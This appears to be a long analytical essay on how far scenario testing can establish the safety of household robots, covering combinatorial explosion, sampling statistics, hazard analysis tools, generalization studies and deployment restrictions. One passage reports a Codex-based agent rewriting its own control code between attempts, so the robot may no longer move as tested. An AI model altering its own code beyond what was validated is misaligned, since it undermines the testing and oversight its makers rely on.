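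The maker of the kitchen robot can build an exact copy of the room to test in. But even if the owner only ever asks for fifty different tasks, there are 312.5 million possible sequences of five, and running them all at one sequence a minute would take nearly 600 years. The order matters because a robot that has cut up raw chicken should not use the same board for salad until somebody has washed it. Tsai and colleagues note that two different histories can leave a scene looking identical, even though the next action is safe after only one of them. They propose tests that keep the final scene fixed and vary what happened before it.

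The owner will not limit requests to fifty tasks either. Even in a kitchen where the maker knows every object, the instruction "Clean the oven with whatever is under the sink" could lead the robot to mix bleach and ammonia.

Open tasks are therefore a bigger problem than open places, at least when the robot has hands that can carry out the tasks. A machine that accepted any instruction but could only read recipes aloud would not scald anybody. The second premise is true of both robots, but its importance should be judged by the number of different ways the robot can cause harm rather than the number of situations it can meet. A maker can reduce the ways a robot can cause harm without knowing anything about its customers' homes.

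### How different cars are

Robotaxis are tested with scenarios even though they operate in an open domain. A geofence limits where they drive, but not what they encounter there. Ed Olson, who runs the driverless-vehicle company May Mobility, gave Tech Brew (2026) the example of a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. Poddey and colleagues developed their account of open contexts mainly for vehicles on public roads.

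Many surprises involve only familiar objects. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Philip Koopman draws on about thirty years of work on self-driving car safety to describe two scenes with a person, a pole and a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and then go. If the person is a construction worker holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any decent set of training data includes people, poles and stop signs, but the right behaviour depends on how they are related. Koopman considers the number of such cases infinite for practical purposes.

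Conditions can also change across a whole city at once. In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman treats stopping at one dead traffic light as the minimum for a robotaxi, and asks what happens when a power cut disables every light. If 98% of a thousand cars cope, the other twenty get into trouble at the same time, inside the same geofence.

Robotaxis already carry passengers in a domain that nobody has fully covered. Koopman says companies have in effect conceded this by employing remote assistants, people who help when a car's software can't determine what to do. He thinks the question was always whether engineers could catch enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable, not whether they could catch them all. He thinks the industry hasn't reached that point and could easily need another decade. Still, cars and household robots share the problem of incomplete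 coverage, and it hasn't stopped companies from making a safety case for cars that rests partly on things other than coverage.

Cars do have advantages over general-purpose robots, starting with their single task. A car can also only steer, speed up, slow down and signal. When something strange appears, whether it is a disco ball or a horse, slowing down and keeping clear is usually a reasonable response, so engineers do not have to anticipate every kind of surprise. For a robot holding a kettle, the sensible action depends on what the surprise is.

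Traffic law gives engineers a written standard of conduct that other road users know and mostly follow. A tester can use it to judge who should have given way. Kitchens have no equivalent written standard, and the people in them have no agreed rules for moving around each other.

Perhaps most important, a car that cannot continue has an accepted fallback. It can pull over and wait, although stopping in a bad place may create other dangers. A robot that freezes halfway through frying an egg leaves the pan on the heat. The braking itself can also do harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment with a fixed robot arm carrying water. When the controller did not account for the liquid, the arm stopped in 0.73 seconds, and the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller did account for it, the arm stopped in 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. The gentler stop took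 just 0.14 seconds longer, but a robot can use it only if it knows that it is carrying a liquid and starts to brake early enough.

### What a sample can measure

The third premise, that tests reach a vanishing share of the domain, invites a reply from opinion polling. A pollster who asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters about a candidate will usually get within about three percentage points of the right answer, whether the country has a million voters or a billion. At 95% confidence, the margin of error is approximately:

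1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of voters who support the candidate, and n is the number of voters in the sample. The formula does not include the size of the population. Similarly, a maker that could draw 1,000 jobs at random from everything its robots will do would know their success rate to within about three percentage points, even if the number of possible jobs were infinite. Wiesbrock reasons this way when judging learned systems by their failure rates.

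But a random sample is hard to get. A pollster can start from a register of voters, but nobody has a register of the jobs people will give a robot that is not yet on sale. Poddey and colleagues call this the representativeness challenge. They add that the relevant features of the surroundings depend on the machine. Metal structures matter to a car that uses radar, for example, while heat may be irrelevant to one without a heat sensor. A sample of kitchens that is representative for one robot may therefore not be representative for another with different sensors.

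The rarity of serious harm is a bigger obstacle. Koopman compares severe crashes with lottery jackpots. A million tickets for Powerball, an American lottery, would probably not include a jackpot winner, because the odds of winning are about 1 in 292 million. Suppose one robot seriously injures somebody once in 10,000 jobs, and another once in a million. Over 1,000 random jobs, the more dangerous robot has a 90% chance of injuring nobody and the safer one a 99.9% chance, so an injury-free record hardly helps a buyer tell them apart. The required sample grows as the harm becomes rarer, regardless of the number of possible situations.

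*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, by the assurance company DNV, discusses a partial remedy using the example of one car following another. At most speeds and distances, nothing dramatic happens when the car in front brakes, and random tests drawn from ordinary driving may use up almost the whole test budget on such cases. DNV asks whether testers can concentrate on the dangerous cases and still calculate how common accidents are in normal use.

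A thousand tests can sometimes be enough to estimate the rate of a rare accident. Suppose a household robot carries something hot past a small child in one job in 10,000, and spills it on the child 1% of those times, which makes one scalding per million jobs. A thousand random jobs would probably not include this situation. A thousand tests of the situation itself, with a doll and lukewarm water, would produce about ten spills. The maker could then multiply the 1% by the one in 10,000 to get one in a million. But it can only do this for a situation that it has thought of and whose frequency it knows.

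The number of kinds of situation matters again when engineers want to lower the accident rate, not just measure it. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) imagines a car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. In a billion miles of testing, engineers will see about 1,000 surprises. If there are only 100 kinds, equally common, each will turn up about ten times, and with luck the engineers will fix them all. If there are 100,000 kinds, the engineers will see only about 1% of them, and fixing all of those would lengthen the distance between surprises from 1 million miles to just 1.01 million.

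The engineers could at least find out which of these positions they were in by counting the kinds of surprise that appeared only once in the log. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be the only one of their kind, and the Good-Turing estimate of the probability that the next surprise would be of a new kind would be about 99%. With 100 kinds, almost every surprise would share its kind with another in the log.

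Koopman's numbers are invented, and the slides have a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", which means that many rare kinds of event together make up a large share of all events. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warns that such a distribution could defeat a simple cycle of driving, failing and fixing. Some fixes may also not work. Koopman mentions a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help train Waymo's robotaxis to stop for school buses. Household robots may face a heavier tail than cars because their tasks are open-ended, but too few work in ordinary homes for anyone to have measured it.

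The third premise is therefore a good objection to trying to find and repair every fault by running scenarios, but a poor objection to using a fair sample to measure how often a robot fails, provided that the failures are common enough to show up.

### Covering hazards

Another reply is that a maker should count hazards instead of scenarios. An evening in a kitchen can unfold in countless ways, but a person can be hurt in relatively few, such as burns, cuts, crushing, falls, poisoning, choking and electric shock. Safety standards already take this approach. The current version of the personal care standard, from ISO (2014), lists the significant hazards in an annex and applies to robots in their intended use or in reasonably foreseeable conditions.

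For some hazards this works well. If an arm is too weak to crush a hand, the maker doesn't need to test it in a thousand scenes with hands in them. Sinha and colleagues explain that traditional robot safety has a compact mathematical form, in which certain physical states are unsafe and the controller must keep the robot and its surroundings out of them. They contrast this with hazards that depend on what objects are for. No formula based on positions and forces captures the difference between a blanket on a bed and a blanket on a heater. The few kinds of possible injury can be caused in many ways. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) had already questioned the emphasis in industry standards on specifically identified hazards, based on experience with vehicles on the road.

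Chen and colleagues built ARGOS to write the long list automatically. In an ordinary hazard analysis, analysts go through a robot's functions one by one and consider what could go wrong with each. ARGOS instead starts from an instruction or a short description of a scene, such as delivering hot soup while a child is playing. A parser splits it into units, including the child and the delivery. The program looks up each unit in a set of expert-written rules and retrieves its physical attributes. For instance, a child moves sideways quickly and unpredictably, and a delivery requires a steady load and a gentle grip.

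A language model receives the scene and the attributes, and has to work out how one to three of the factors could lead to harm. For the child and the delivery, it described a robot that brakes hard to avoid the child and spills soup on them. In a second stage, ARGOS looks up the relevant safety standards and the robot's limits, and writes a requirement that an engineer could test. In this case, the requirement limited how sharply the robot may brake while carrying something hot.

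The attributes can change the requirement completely. In a scene with a rose and a balloon, a method that didn't use attributes treated the rose as an ordinary obstacle and limited the robot's speed to less than 0.1 metres a second, but a thorn can still burst a balloon at that speed. ARGOS retrieved the attribute that the rose has thorns and limited the force of the robot's hand.

Chen and colleagues chose 48 starting scenes involving vulnerable people, hazardous surroundings and risky objects, and ARGOS turned them into 365 hazard scenarios. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the scenarios for physical realism, how rare or hidden the hazards were, and usefulness in writing requirements. ARGOS averaged 8.21 for rare or hidden hazards, compared with 6.73 for the same underlying model without the added attributes.

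Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems then gave 108 scenarios marks out of ten without knowing which method had produced them. For rare hazards, ARGOS averaged 7.26, the plain model 6.43, and a version told to reason through the physics step by step 5.29. The reviewers dismissed much of the step-by-step output as "Correct Nonsense" because it kept repeating generic dangers such as slipping. The automated judge's scores were about 1.5 points higher than theirs. Each method had only 36 scenarios if the 108 were split evenly, and the scores varied by two points or more, so ARGOS's lead of 0.8 points over the plain model could be due to chance. Its lead of nearly two points over step-by-step reasoning is less likely to be due to chance.

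None of these scores shows that the list of hazards is complete. Even "Physical Risk Coverage", as Chen and colleagues call it, on which ARGOS scored 7.81 and the plain model 6.96, is a rating from the automated judge, not a share of a known set of hazards. A better test would count how many hazards from an independent list, such as accidents in hospital records, ARGOS had predicted from the scene alone. That test would still leave out injuries that only a robot could cause.

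ARGOS also has gaps that more computing would not close. An attribute that the experts left out of the rules may never enter the analysis, and the limit of three factors risks missing hazards that involve more, as t-way coverage does. People chose the 48 scenes, and no robot acted out any of the 365 scenarios. Chen and colleagues present ARGOS as an assistant to safety experts, not a replacement, which seems right, because a list of hazards that an expert can extend is valuable even if nobody can prove it complete.

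The list can also improve the tests. Tsai and colleagues suggest having a robot hand a person a glass that is cold, warm or dangerously hot, while keeping everything else the same. These three tests reveal more about the risk of burns than testing the robot with cold glasses in a hundred different kitchens, and they may show that the robot needs a heat sensor.

A maker that derives all its tests from its own list may also fail to detect its own mistaken assumptions because, as Poddey and colleagues warn, a team often uses the same simplified picture of the world to design a system and to test it. The remedy is to include some test conditions that the team did not specify. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, followed a ten-month test campaign for a robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet lamps and has to switch them off when people come near.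 The company, Kelo, had carried out a standard hazard analysis. Its engineers also took the robot into real buildings two or three times a week, without formal test cases, and tried to make it fail. They found corner cases that the risk assessment could have missed, although the robot had only one job and drove along routes that they had set themselves.

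## Whether test results carry over to new homes and tasks

A maker usually can't test a household robot in the homes of the people who will buy it, so it uses tests in some homes to predict what the robot will do in others. Generalization is a learned policy's ability to work in situations that its training did not include. The better a policy generalizes, the weaker the fourth premise of the argument against coverage, which is that safety in tested cases does not establish safety in untested ones.

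Policies handle some changes better than others. A tester can swap the objects, rearrange the furniture, dim the lights, reword the instruction, ask for a new task, or install the same policy on a robot with longer arms. A success rate for "new situations" is hard to interpret unless the tester reports which of these changed.

### New homes

Physical Intelligence, whose AI runs Robot.com's humanoid, has measured how much the number of homes in the training data matters. In *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025), the company trained several versions of a vision-language-action model (VLA) for two-armed wheeled robots, using recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 or 104 locations. Every version used the same amount of data, so only the variety differed.

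The researchers tested these versions in mock kitchens and bedrooms that were absent from the training data. The robots had to put dishes in a sink, put an object in a drawer, pick up laundry and make a bed. Average scores generally rose with the number of training locations. The version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as a comparison model trained on data from the test rooms themselves.

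This is encouraging for testers because if a robot does as well in unfamiliar rooms as in rooms it has practised in, a few unfamiliar rooms can serve as a sample of the rest. But training in a hundred homes was not enough by itself. In the first stage of training the full model, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including other kinds of robot and the web. Versions trained without this extra data did much worse, even one that had practised in the test rooms.

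Black and colleagues also tested the robots in three real homes, with ten trials of each task, and got results similar to those in the mock rooms. Many of the tasks took two to five minutes. Earlier experiments with learned policies in new homes had mostly involved simpler tasks that took less than a minute, and the robots often failed at them.

The scores measure how much of a task the robot completed, so a robot that moves two of four dishes into the sink gets about half marks. The robots still had trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with cabinets that were hard to open. Sometimes an arm blocked the camera's view of the spill it was meant to wipe, and sometimes a robot opened and closed the same drawer several times. The first two problems depend on the home, so a robot that cannot work a particular handle will probably fail at that drawer every day.

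### New objects, wording, tasks and bodies

A post accompanying Physical Intelligence's paper *π0.5* (2025) reports that the robot succeeded 83% of the time with familiar kinds of object and 94% of the time with kinds missing from its training, which included a funnel, a pill bottle and a lighter. The higher rate doesn't mean that unfamiliar objects are easier to handle, because the robot only had to put them in a drawer, while the familiar objects came up in a wider range of tasks.

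The company then removed parts of the training data to see what each contributed. Without the web data, success with unfamiliar objects fell from 94% to 74%, while success with familiar ones barely changed, from 83% to 82%. Without the recordings of stationary robots in other homes, success fell to 31% with unfamiliar objects and 57% with familiar ones. A maker that changes its training data could therefore weaken one ability while its tests of another still look fine, so it needs to test each ability separately after an update.

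The wording of instructions also affects results. The company's later model, π0.7, came out in April 2026. The paper *π0.7* (2026) describes 14 sequences of three to six instructions, given to robots in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. The new model followed more of the instructions than its predecessors did. In separate tabletop tests, all the models managed simple requests such as "pick up the spoon", but the older ones did much worse when the researchers asked for the object they would use to eat soup.

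The researchers also asked the robot to do the opposite of what its training data showed, by putting dishes in the rubbish bin and rubbish in the dish bin. Earlier models struggled, because a policy that has always seen the same thing happen in a scene may repeat it regardless of the instruction. The new model did much better, but when the task was to move food from the microwave to the fridge instead of the other way round, it succeeded only with the help of generated pictures of what each step should achieve. Owners are likely to give unusual instructions when something is wrong, such as when a fork is on the plate that normally goes into the microwave.

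One failure resulted from how people explained the task. According to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can figure out tasks*, an early experiment with an air fryer had a success rate of 5%. A researcher called Shi said the team spent about half an hour improving its explanation of the task, and the rate rose to 95% with the same air fryer. A tester who tries only the improved wording will overestimate how well the robot does for an owner who says whatever comes to mind, and nobody can list every wording that owners might use.

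New tasks remain harder than new rooms. *π0.7* reports success rates that were often above 90% for tasks in the training data, but between 60% and 80% for new tasks and for familiar tasks on a robot that had never done them. Failures were at least twice as common in the second group. The new tasks that worked without help were short, such as scooping rice into a cooker or wiping headphones. When the researchers told the robot to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, with no further guidance, it made a few false starts and did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step.

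Even the air fryer was not completely new. Physical Intelligence's post about the model, *π0.7* (2026), describes a long search of the training data that found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer in someone's home, along with related recordings from a public dataset. The researchers concede that with so much varied data, they can't be sure which tasks are new to the robot. This makes the 60% to 80% range hard to apply, because it may describe tasks similar to those in the training data, and the rate for other tasks could be lower.

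Changing the robot's body produced one of the best results, but also a problem for safety tests. The company had recorded small, light robots folding shirts, and it then used the same model to fold shirts with a pair of much heavier industrial arms. The model succeeded 80% of the time. Ten experienced human operators, who had also never folded shirts with the heavy arms, succeeded 80.6% of the time by remote control. But the heavy arms moved differently from the small ones, gripping the cloth from directly above instead of at an angle. In another task, putting a shirt in a bag, a large robot used one arm where the robots in the training data had used two. The model could still do the job on a new body, but force and clearance measurements from the small robots would not describe how the large ones moved.

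### Robots that have to find the work themselves

In all these experiments, somebody told the robot what to do. *RobotAgentBench* (Mao, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead gave robots only a general situation and some information about the user, so the robot had to look around, decide what needed doing, and do it. The four situations were preparing dinner, hosting guests, getting ready to leave and tidying a room. Each came in 30 versions with different layouts, lighting, clutter and starting positions. Most of the tests used a simulated AgiBot G1, a wheeled robot with two arms.

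Mao and colleagues compared two kinds of system. Eleven were robot policies working alone, including π0.5. The others were agents, in which a general AI system such as OpenAI's Codex is involved in controlling the robot. In most agents, the AI system plans the work, and it can move the robot by writing code, calling a learned policy, or doing both. The table shows four of the systems. All scores are out of 100.

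| System | Specified tasks | Finding tasks | Coping with disturbances | Open-ended situations | Share of time stuck or idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5 (policy alone) | 11.3 | 0.7 | 44.2 | 1.0 | 88.3% |
| OpenWAM-Alpha (policy alone) | 13.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 2.0 | 84.6% |
| Codex, writing code | 32.4 | 35.2 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 33.7% |
| Codex, mixing code and InternVLA-A1.5 | 42.5 | 37.2 | 50.8 | 15.4 | 12.1% |

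In the open-ended situations, the policies working alone scored between 0.3 and 2.0 and rarely started anything. InternVLA-A1.5 touched the relevant objects for only 2.3% of the tasks it should have found, and it spent most of its time idle or moving at random. The agents scored between 3.7 and 15.4. They often chose sensible tasks but could not carry them out and kept retrying. In one example, Codex retried a single step until time ran out.

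Scores on specified tasks did not predict scores on open-ended ones well, at least among the policies working alone. Xiaomi Robotics-1 had the highest score on specified tasks, 18.1, but scored only 0.4 in the open-ended situations. MolmoAct2 had the lowest score on specified tasks, 4.3, but the second-highest open-ended score, 1.9. The differences between the open-ended scores are small enough that they could be due to chance, but these results give no evidence that a maker could predict how a robot would handle "get the house ready for guests" by testing it task by task.

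InternVLA-A1.5 also generalized unevenly. It was better than every other policy and several agents at coping with disturbances, such as a person moving the coffee machine while the robot pours beans into it, but it was among the worst at finding tasks.

In Mao and colleagues' benchmark, π0.5 scored 13.1 on specified tasks and 1.1 in the open-ended situations. These scores do not contradict Physical Intelligence's much better results for π0.5, because the robot, the tasks and the scoring were all different. Mao and colleagues did not test π0.7. All 50 layouts in their benchmark derive from a single real home with its walls, furniture and colours changed, so the benchmark contains less variety than the number of layouts might suggest.

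To check the simulation, Mao and colleagues ran some of the tests with a physical robot. On these tests, Codex's open-ended score fell from 8.7 in simulation to 6.0 on the robot, InternVLA-A1.5's from 1.4 to 1.0, and OpenWAM-Alpha's from 2.4 to zero. Codex was well ahead in both settings, but OpenWAM-Alpha scored higher than InternVLA-A1.5 in simulation and lower on the robot.

One version of Codex rewrote its own control code between attempts. After ten rounds, its open-ended score was 10.8, versus 8.4 for ordinary Codex. Such rewriting is useful, but a robot that has rewritten its code ten times may no longer move as it did when its maker tested it, which is a problem for anyone relying on those tests.

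### What twenty trials can show

Research papers on robot policies often report a small number of trials. *LAPT-Scale* (2026), for example, used 20 trials for each of its original tasks on a real robot. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials, its estimated success rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A robot whose true success rate was at the lower limit would have only a 2.5% chance of 18 or more successes, and one at the upper limit would have only a 2.5% chance of 18 or fewer.

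Comparisons between familiar and new places are weaker still. If a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials in a familiar kitchen and 15 of 20 in a new one, its success rate is 15 percentage points lower in the new kitchen. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.41 for that difference, which is far too high to show that the new kitchen mattered. When two versions of a robot score similarly over a few dozen trials, as Black and colleagues' 104-location version and their comparison model did, the trials could also have missed a moderate real difference between them.

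More trials in the same kitchen would not fix this, because they only measure how the robot performs in that kitchen. If a robot can't open one family's drawers, it will fail all ten attempts for the same reason. A claim about new homes depends most on how many homes were tested. A robot that works well in all three homes tested could, at the same 95% confidence, work well in as few as 29% of all homes. With six out of six, the lower limit is 54%. Both figures assume that the maker picked the homes at random. In practice, it picks homes whose owners agree to let a robot in.

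Some researchers report their results more carefully. The simulations in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026) tested familiar and unseen tasks separately, with 32 attempts at each task. The researchers repeated the whole experiment three times and gave 95% confidence intervals. The LAPT-Scale researchers ran 20 trials of each of their four harder tasks in familiar conditions and 20 more in each of three changed conditions, for a total of 320 trials per method. That is a lot of work, but still too few trials to reliably reveal rare accidents.

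### Success is not safety

All the success rates above leave out most of what a safety engineer would want to know. A robot can fail a task harmlessly, by standing still in front of a full sink, or complete one dangerously, by carrying a knife past somebody's face on the way to the drawer. LAPT-Scale judged success on the real robot by the state of the scene at the end, as many other studies do, so a near miss along the way would not lower the score.

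The scoring rules for π0.5 reward completing the task. The robot gets one point for picking up each dish and one for placing it in the sink. In the tests with unfamiliar objects, it was rewarded for putting a pill bottle or a lighter into a kitchen drawer when told to, although either would be unsafe in a low drawer in a home with a toddler. Black and colleagues explain that the model's commands went straight to simple motor controllers, with no separate program to detect or prevent collisions. Their results are good evidence that the robot can tidy an unfamiliar kitchen, but they don't include a count of collisions.

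Some tests reward careful behaviour but give it little weight. When π0.7 slices a courgette, it can earn one point each for picking up the knife correctly, cutting thin and even slices, and putting the knife back safely. A robot that slices perfectly and then drops the knife on the floor would get two of the three points, the same as one that puts the knife back safely but cuts the slices too thick.

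A higher success rate can come with more accidents. In RobotAgentBench's open-ended situations, the policies working alone were idle for much of the time, and idle robots seldom spill things. The agents attempted more tasks and retried them after failing. Users would want this, but every retry with a glass jug is another chance to break it. A maker should therefore count accidents per hour of activity and per task as well as per trial. Otherwise, a robot that has few accidents because it is idle may appear cautious.

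In *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks*, a survey of research on robots that handle objects over many steps, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) warn that a robot can complete its task and still behave unsafely. They consider benchmarks of ability insufficient for judging whether a robot follows safe procedures, and they found too few safety benchmarks designed for robots that handle objects. Some existing measures check a plan for hazards before the robot moves, others count only successes without a safety violation, and others measure how the robot makes contact or recovers from errors. Results from these different measures are hard to combine.

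Kim and colleagues count robustness as evidence of safety only if researchers link it to reduced hazards. By that standard, InternVLA-A1.5's score of 44.2 for coping with disturbances measures ability. It would be evidence about safety if the disturbances included a child reaching for the coffee machine and the testers recorded how often the robot hit the child's hand.

### How much smooth generalization would help

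If robot policies eventually generalize smoothly, so that small changes in a situation cause only small changes in how a robot moves, testers could estimate its behavior between tested cases, much as they already do for factory arms. Scenario tests would then be a good way to predict how often a robot will fail to finish the dishes. The π0.5 results suggest that smooth generalization is a reasonable hope for ordinary chores in ordinary homes.

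Test results would be less reliable for predicting harm, because a small change in movement can have a large effect. Suppose a robot puts mugs down with a typical error (standard deviation) of 1 cm, and a mug falls if its centre goes over the edge of the table. If the robot aims for a spot 3 cm from the edge, about one mug in 740 will fall. If clutter forces it to aim for a spot 1 cm from the edge, about one in six will. The policy has generalized well, since the robot is equally accurate in both cases, but the accident rate is nearly 120 times higher. A maker that had tested only on tidy tables would greatly underestimate the risk on cluttered ones.

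This problem is manageable if the maker knows that the distance to the edge matters, because it can then measure the robot's accuracy once and calculate the risk for any table. Rare features of a home are harder to deal with. For example, one kitchen in 200 might have a gas hob with loose knobs at the front, which the robot always brushes against while washing up, turning on the gas. A test in 20 randomly chosen kitchens would have a 90% chance of including no such hob, and a test in 200 kitchens would still have a 37% chance.

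The average success rate over all these kitchens would not reveal the problem either. The robot would finish the washing-up as reliably in the kitchens with loose knobs as in the others, so its score would be just as high even when the room was filling with gas. The maker would have to think of the hob and build one into a test kitchen, or measure something other than whether the dishes were clean.

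## Restricting the place, the tasks and the force

If a maker can't identify every dangerous gas hob through testing, it can bar its robot from kitchens with gas hobs, much as a robotaxi company keeps its cars out of snow. It can also limit which rooms the robot enters, which tasks it does, and which objects and people it works with. Other options are to require a human supervisor or cap the robot's speed, force, mass and stored energy. Some of these restrictions make testing far easier than others, and some work only if the owner remembers them.

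### What each restriction removes from the tests

| Restriction | What it removes | What can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted rooms | Stairs, appliances and furniture in other rooms | The robot, if it knows its position on a map |
| Listed tasks | Unforeseen instructions and most sequences of tasks | The robot, if its software refuses all other tasks |
| Forbidden objects | Hazards of the object itself, such as burns from a hot pan | The robot, if it recognises the object; otherwise the owner |
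| Excluded people | Work near those who are most easily hurt | Mainly the owner, because a robot has to judge age and health by sight |
| Human supervision | Decisions that the robot policy would have to make alone | The company, if the robot won't run without an operator |
| Caps on speed and force | No situations, but the worst injuries from contact in each of them | The motors and their controllers |
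| Caps on mass and stored energy | No situations, but the worst injuries from falls and collisions | The design of the robot |

Banning a single condition can still leave most combinations in place. If the maker of the hypothetical household robot forbids work near a crawling child, the 95 trillion combinations fall to 76 trillion. Confining the robot to one type of floor leaves 19 trillion. Limiting it to a list of tasks helps more than these counts can measure, because the list also rules out unforeseen instructions, which no table of factors included.

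A restriction that exists only in the manual removes almost nothing from what the maker has to test, because the maker has to expect some owners to ignore it. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy, suggests that makers use instructions, warnings, training materials and deployment controls to communicate limits such as "no wet floors" or "no untrained users". A warehouse manager can enforce such limits by training the staff and locking the door, but in a home nearly every user is untrained, and a toddler who can't read the warnings may wander into the kitchen.

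Exponent also describes limits that the robot itself enforces. Software compares the robot's behaviour and surroundings with the limits its maker has validated, and triggers a fallback when the robot approaches one. This is much better than a warning, provided the robot can measure the relevant condition. It can easily measure its own speed, but it cannot directly detect whether a visitor has brittle bones.

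### A robot that only loads the dishwasher

Suppose the maker lets the household robot only load the dishwasher, in a kitchen it has mapped, when no child is present. The room and the job might fix eight of the twenty factors, such as the layout and the wording of the instruction. Twelve remain, and one of them, the nearest person, now has four possible values instead of five. That leaves about 195 million combinations, which the maker could test in about six years at one test a second, instead of three million years.

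This is a huge reduction, but the robot can still hurt somebody in several ways:

- Dirty knives belong in the dishwasher. The robot may drop one, or load it point upwards in the basket where somebody will later put a hand.
- Plates drip. A person can slip on the wet floor, and so can a robot on two legs.
- A dog may stand on the open door to lick the plates while the arm is moving above it.
- Somebody may reach in to add a cup just as the robot pushes the rack back.
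- A glass may break in the gripper, and the robot may then spread the pieces around the rack.

The maker could ban knives and glasses too, at the price of a robot that leaves part of the washing-up on the counter.

To know that it is still inside its domain, the robot has to detect at least the following:

- It is in the mapped kitchen, and nobody has moved the table since it made the map.
- No child is in the room, including behind the counter or below the camera's view.
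- The thing in its gripper is a dish and not, for example, a phone or a pan of hot oil.
- The floor under its feet is dry enough to stand on.
- No hand, paw or tail is in the path of the arm or the rack.

A robot can check its position as easily as a robotaxi can check whether it is inside its geofence. To check the other operating conditions, the robot has to interpret what it sees, and a learned model that does this will sometimes be wrong.

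If a child comes into the kitchen during one load in twenty, and the robot fails to notice the child 2% of the time, it will work beside an unnoticed child in one load in a thousand. At one load a day, this happens about once every three years in each home, but about ten times a day across 10,000 homes. Most of those loads will end harmlessly. The rule against working near children reduces the exposure by a factor of fifty, and that factor depends entirely on how reliably the robot detects them.

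The maker therefore can't remove children from its tests, and still has to send a child-sized doll into the kitchen while the robot is holding a knife. But the rule changes the standard for passing. The robot has to notice the child, keep the knife away from the child's face, put the knife down and stop, which a tester can write down and check. Without the rule, it would have to finish loading safely around the child, which could mean almost anything.

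### Factories first

Agility Robotics, which makes the two-legged robot Digit, plans to start with strict limits and relax them in stages. *Built for the Real World* explains that the company chose manufacturing, logistics and distribution because it could make and check assumptions about the people and spaces there.

Digit's early safety systems show how a restriction can create a new danger. The third generation of the robot had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but when communication with the controller failed, the robot fell over. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, unlike a factory arm, which usually stops when it loses power. Agility later put a dedicated safety computer on board, which can intervene when the main control system makes a bad decision and bring Digit to a controlled stop before the power goes off.

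The company did not consider this enough to protect people. Every Digit in the field works in a workcell, an area behind physical barriers. These barriers protect people regardless of what the robot's policy does or whether a camera recognises them.

Agility calls its next stage cooperative safety, in which the robot shares a space with people without barriers but keeps a safe distance from them. Melonee Wise, then its chief product officer, said in 2025 that no humanoid had reached this stage (Tech Briefs, 2025). She contrasted it with collaborative safety, in which a person and a robot can touch the same object at the same time. A home robot needs collaborative safety to hand somebody a cup. In September 2026 Agility unveiled a humanoid that it had designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026).

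Agility intends to expand from factories and warehouses to other places with trained staff, such as the back rooms of hospitals and shops, then to places where the robot meets the public, and finally to homes. The company expects each stage to need more advanced technology and more evidence of safety.

Agility Robotics' *The Realistic Pathway to Home* attributes the delay in bringing robots into homes to capability, cost and safety. Sales of robots that stack pallets and move plastic totes are meant to pay for the remaining work and bring down the price. On safety, Agility considers a robot that works 95% of the time unacceptable and wants third parties to validate a statistical estimate of the risk of injury. The problems it has yet to solve for homes include falls, joints that pinch a person who is moving a switched-off robot, and poor decisions about whether to pick up something heavy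 or hot.

The restricted stage has brought in little revenue so far. Agility reported revenue of $174,362 for the first half of 2026 and sold no robots in that period, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). It had commitments for nine facilities, and a related party had ordered 1,000 robots to ship in 2027. The robots are also expensive and new, so the low revenue doesn't prove that customers dislike workcells, but a company in this position has a strong financial reason to move its robots out of them soon.

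### Homes first

The robot company 1X has chosen the opposite order. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced a $20,000 humanoid for the home, with the first deliveries due in 2026. 1X took orders for 10,000 robots in five days. Bernt Børnich, its chief executive, told NVIDIA's podcast that robots "have to live and learn among us" if they are to learn to be careful around a pet or hold a door for an elderly person.

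1X leaves the place fairly open and restricts the robot's body instead. According to 1X's *NEO*, the robot weighs 66 pounds (30 kg), wears a soft polymer lattice under a knitted suit, and has covers that keep fingers out of its joints. Motors move its limbs by pulling on tendons, a method 1X describes as low-energy.

NEO also can't pick up things that are very heavy, hot or sharp, Børnich says in Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, and an owner can bar it from parts of the home. Artificial Corner's *From AI Slop to Robotics Slop* says the robot enforces these limits itself, and that its software slows it down in tight spaces. If so, NEO has to recognise a hot pan before touching it. Taken literally, the rule would also stop NEO from unloading much of a dishwasher that has just finished its cycle, because the plates are hot and the knives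 are sharp.

When NEO doesn't know how to do a chore, the owner can schedule an employee of 1X to guide it remotely. This makes testing easier in one respect, because a person who has never seen a kitchen before still knows that a blanket doesn't belong on a heater. But the tasks are no longer limited to a fixed list, since the owner may now ask for chores that the robot's policy can't do. Tests also need to cover tired operators and slow internet connections. If sending the picture, reacting to it and sending back a command take half a second in total, a hand moving at one metre a second travels 50 cm before it responds.

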